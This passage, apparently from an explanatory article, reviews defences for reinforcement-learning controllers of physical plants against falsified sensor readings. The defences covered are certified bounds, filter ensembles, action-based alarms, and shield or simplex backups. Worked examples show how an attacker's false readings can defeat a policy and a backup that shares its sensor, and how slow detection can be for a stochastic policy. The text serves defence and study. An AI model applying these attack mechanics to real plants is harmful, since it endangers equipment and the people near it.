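The operator could add more noise, but this makes control worse even when there is no attack. In the imaginary plant, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes *x* vary around its target with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Covering an attack with a total of 6 at the same level as one with a total of 0.1 would require 60 times as much noise.

Another kind of certificate covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't weaken as the run gets longer. CROP, a method by Li and colleagues, uses the gap between the estimated values of the best two actions to calculate how large a false change to the input can be without changing the decision. Guaranteeing a whole run with such certificates requires tracking every decision an attacker might be able to change. If there are 20 of these decisions with two possible actions each, there are over a million possible runs.

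Li and colleagues' own method guarantees a minimum for a measure of return that penalises variation between runs. They tested it on Lunar Lander, on balancing a pole on a cart, and on a simple model of when to replace a machine. Training the policy to avoid risk usually raised the guaranteed minimum at first, but too much caution lowered it again. The guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence, but it is calculated from sampled runs, so for a real plant it would be only as reliable as the simulator. The calculation also assumes that the attack changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that this captures the long-term effects, and an earlier proof supports it for one related method, but the assumption is a strong one if the attacker can keep responding to the plant.

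Certificates exist for training data as well. The method in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes training partly random to limit the harm from a certain amount of poisoned data. It doesn't protect the finished policy from false readings.

### Filters and alarms

A developer who can't retrain a policy can try to filter attacks out of its readings. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for a simulated driving policy with 25 inputs. The first adds a little random noise to disrupt the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings, so it tends to lose anything abnormal. The third, principal component analysis, keeps only the main patterns in which normal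 readings vary together. The policy receives the average of the three results.

The table shows average results over 100 runs on a motorway and 100 in a merging task. For each measure, the single-filter figure is the best result from any of the three filters.

| | Motorway reward | Motorway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
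| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, best single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The combination did far better than any single filter. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the filters make up for each other's weaknesses, though they didn't test this explanation. They also report no attack-free runs with the filters on, so the filters' effect on normal driving is unknown.

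These tests used a weak attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method, and the attacker calculated each change for the policy without the filters. An adaptive attacker would treat the filters and the policy as one system and look for changes that survive the filtering. Rathbun and colleagues did something similar when they trained a backdoor to respond to what was left of a trigger after cleaning. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences, notes that attacks which improve a change over several steps often beat single-step ones. In the voltage-control experiments, a multi-step attack caused violations even in a controller trained to resist the single-step version. Mohan and colleagues list stronger attacks as future work. Until someone tries them, the low collision rates show only that the filters stop an attacker who doesn't know about them.

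A detector can monitor a policy's actions for signs of an attack instead of checking for unusual sensor readings. Wu and colleagues describe AD3, which learns how a policy's actions normally follow one another and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It is less sensitive to attacks that are infrequent or target a particular action, and it can raise many false alarms in short tasks, where it has few actions to analyse.

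This is harder when the policy is stochastic, meaning it chooses its actions partly at random. Suppose a cooling controller normally picks an unusually high setpoint in 5 per cent of its decisions, and an attacker raises this to 10 per cent. A single high setpoint would not prove an attack, and the excess would take about 170 decisions to reach three standard deviations above normal, a common alarm threshold. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 hours. An attacker who needs only a few bad decisions at the right moment would finish long before then.

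Randomness can also help a policy under attack, as in the three-state example, where a random policy earned more than the policy that is best without an attack. A designer may have to choose between a policy that is harder to exploit and one that is easier to monitor. Recording the random numbers behind each decision would help a little with monitoring, because an investigator could replay the decision and check whether the command came from the policy. The replay wouldn't reveal a false reading, since it would use the same reading and give the same command.

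Other detectors check whether readings agree with each other and with the physics of the plant. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, warn that some attacks are undetectable, so a plant also needs a way to stay safe when no alarm goes off. An alarm is useful only if something then returns the plant to a safe state. Lu and colleagues found just 30 papers on this kind of recovery from 2014 to 2023, compared with a large literature on detection.

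### Limits outside the network

Other defences limit the damage a policy can do if it is fooled. Examples are shields, interlocks and the simplex arrangement, in which an unproven controller runs the plant while conditions are safe and a simple, proven controller takes over when they aren't.

The imaginary plant shows how a simplex arrangement works. Its deviation *x* can't recover once it passes 5, and the worst possible command takes it from *x* to 1.2*x* + 1. From *x* = 3, that gives 4.6, which is still recoverable. The fragile neural policy can therefore run the plant while the reading is between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a simple backup pushes back towards zero at full strength. Without the backup, an error of 0.1 in the reading was enough to push the plant past recovery in four steps. With it, the same error can't take *x* beyond about 4.7. The plant can still perform badly, but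 it stays recoverable whatever the policy does.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, tested a related design that combines a detector with a shield. They first searched for small displacements that made a simulated machine fail later, such as a robot falling or an aircraft leaving its flight limits. They then trained the detector to recognise the dangerous states and a second policy, the shield, to take over and escape when the detector detects one. Neither needs access to the original policy's weights.

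The tests covered 20 policies for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft. The shield prevented between 82.6 and 100 per cent of the failures that the original attacks would have caused. For a model of the F-16 fighter, it prevented 96.4 per cent. On average, returns differed from those of the original policies by 5.78 per cent.

Xiong and colleagues then ran the search again on the shielded policies, so that the attacker could adapt to the shield. The new search found 97 per cent fewer dangerous states on the F-16 model but only 23 per cent fewer on a humanoid robot, where the shield had stopped 92 per cent of the original attacks. Testing only the original attacks would have made the humanoid look much safer than it was.

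The researchers don't claim that the shield is guaranteed to work. Its backup is a trained policy, not a proven controller, and no policy can rescue a robot that is already certain to fall. The attacks moved the simulated machine, as a bump or a gust might, and the detector received the machine's true state. The results therefore don't show how the shield would respond to falsified sensor readings.

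### When the shield reads the same false sensor

A false sensor reading can defeat both the policy and its shield. Suppose the sensor in the imaginary plant reads 0.5 too low, the backup uses the same sensor, and the attacker can make the policy push upwards whenever the policy is in control.

| Step | True *x* | Reading | Controller in charge | Next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Policy | +1 |
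| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Policy | +1 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.70 | Policy | +1 |
| 3 | 3.64 | 3.14 | Backup | −1 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 2.87 | Policy | +1 |
| 5 | 5.04 | 4.54 | Backup | −1 |

The backup hands control back at step 4 because the reading has fallen below 3, but the true deviation is still 3.37. One more bad command takes the plant past the point from which it can recover, even though both controllers and the switch between them worked as designed.

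The designer could make the backup take over earlier. With a threshold of 2 instead of 3, the plant would survive any constant error of up to about 1.3, but the learned policy would have a smaller range to operate in. A second sensor for the backup is a better solution. If that sensor is accurate, the policy's false readings can't take *x* beyond 4.6, however large they are.

The sensors have to avoid shared components such as a gateway, because an attacker who controls the gateway can change every reading sent through it. Lu and colleagues describe systems that exclude a faulty sensor when several measure the same thing, but note that attackers increasingly falsify several at once. Suppose three thermometers read 7, 7 and 12°C. A system that trusts the majority will discard the 12, which is right if that sensor has failed and wrong if an attacker has falsified the other two. Sensors of different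 types, with separate wiring, are harder to falsify together.

Some physical limits work without digital readings. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, and a heater can't deliver more power than its fuse allows. An attacker with only network access can't change either one. But these limits wouldn't prevent a controller from wasting energy or starting a compressor too often, and stopping the equipment can itself be dangerous, as with a walking robot on a staircase.

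### Which defences have faced an attacker on real equipment

The four groups protect against different attacks, and only a few have faced an attacker outside a simulator.

| Defence | What it can stop | Did tests include an adaptive attacker? | Tests on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | False readings or commands similar in size and type to those in training | Yes, in the best studies | Yes, on a four-legged robot |
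| Certified bounds | Any false readings within a very small budget | Not needed within that budget | No published test apparent |
| Filters and alarms | Readings or behaviour that look unusual | Rarely | Yes, for backdoors in a robot arm |
| Shields, simplex and interlocks | Commands that would cross a known limit, if the check has true readings | Partly, in simulation | Fixed limits are in service, but no published attack test on those plants is apparent |

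Robust training has the best experimental record, because the retrained walking robot stayed upright against new attackers trained specifically to topple it. The test covered only one machine on flat ground, and the result doesn't apply to a chemical plant. Wu and colleagues note that most defences suit particular kinds of attack, that many work only in controlled experiments, and that researchers have no common standard for comparing them.

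Fixed limits have been in service for months or years in the cooling plants and at Yokkaichi, but apparently no one has published a test of them under attack. They are the only defences covered here that can work without anyone predicting how the network will fail. Whether they would stop a determined attacker depends largely on the wiring, which a plant's engineers can check by listing the sensors each limit relies on and who could change their readings.
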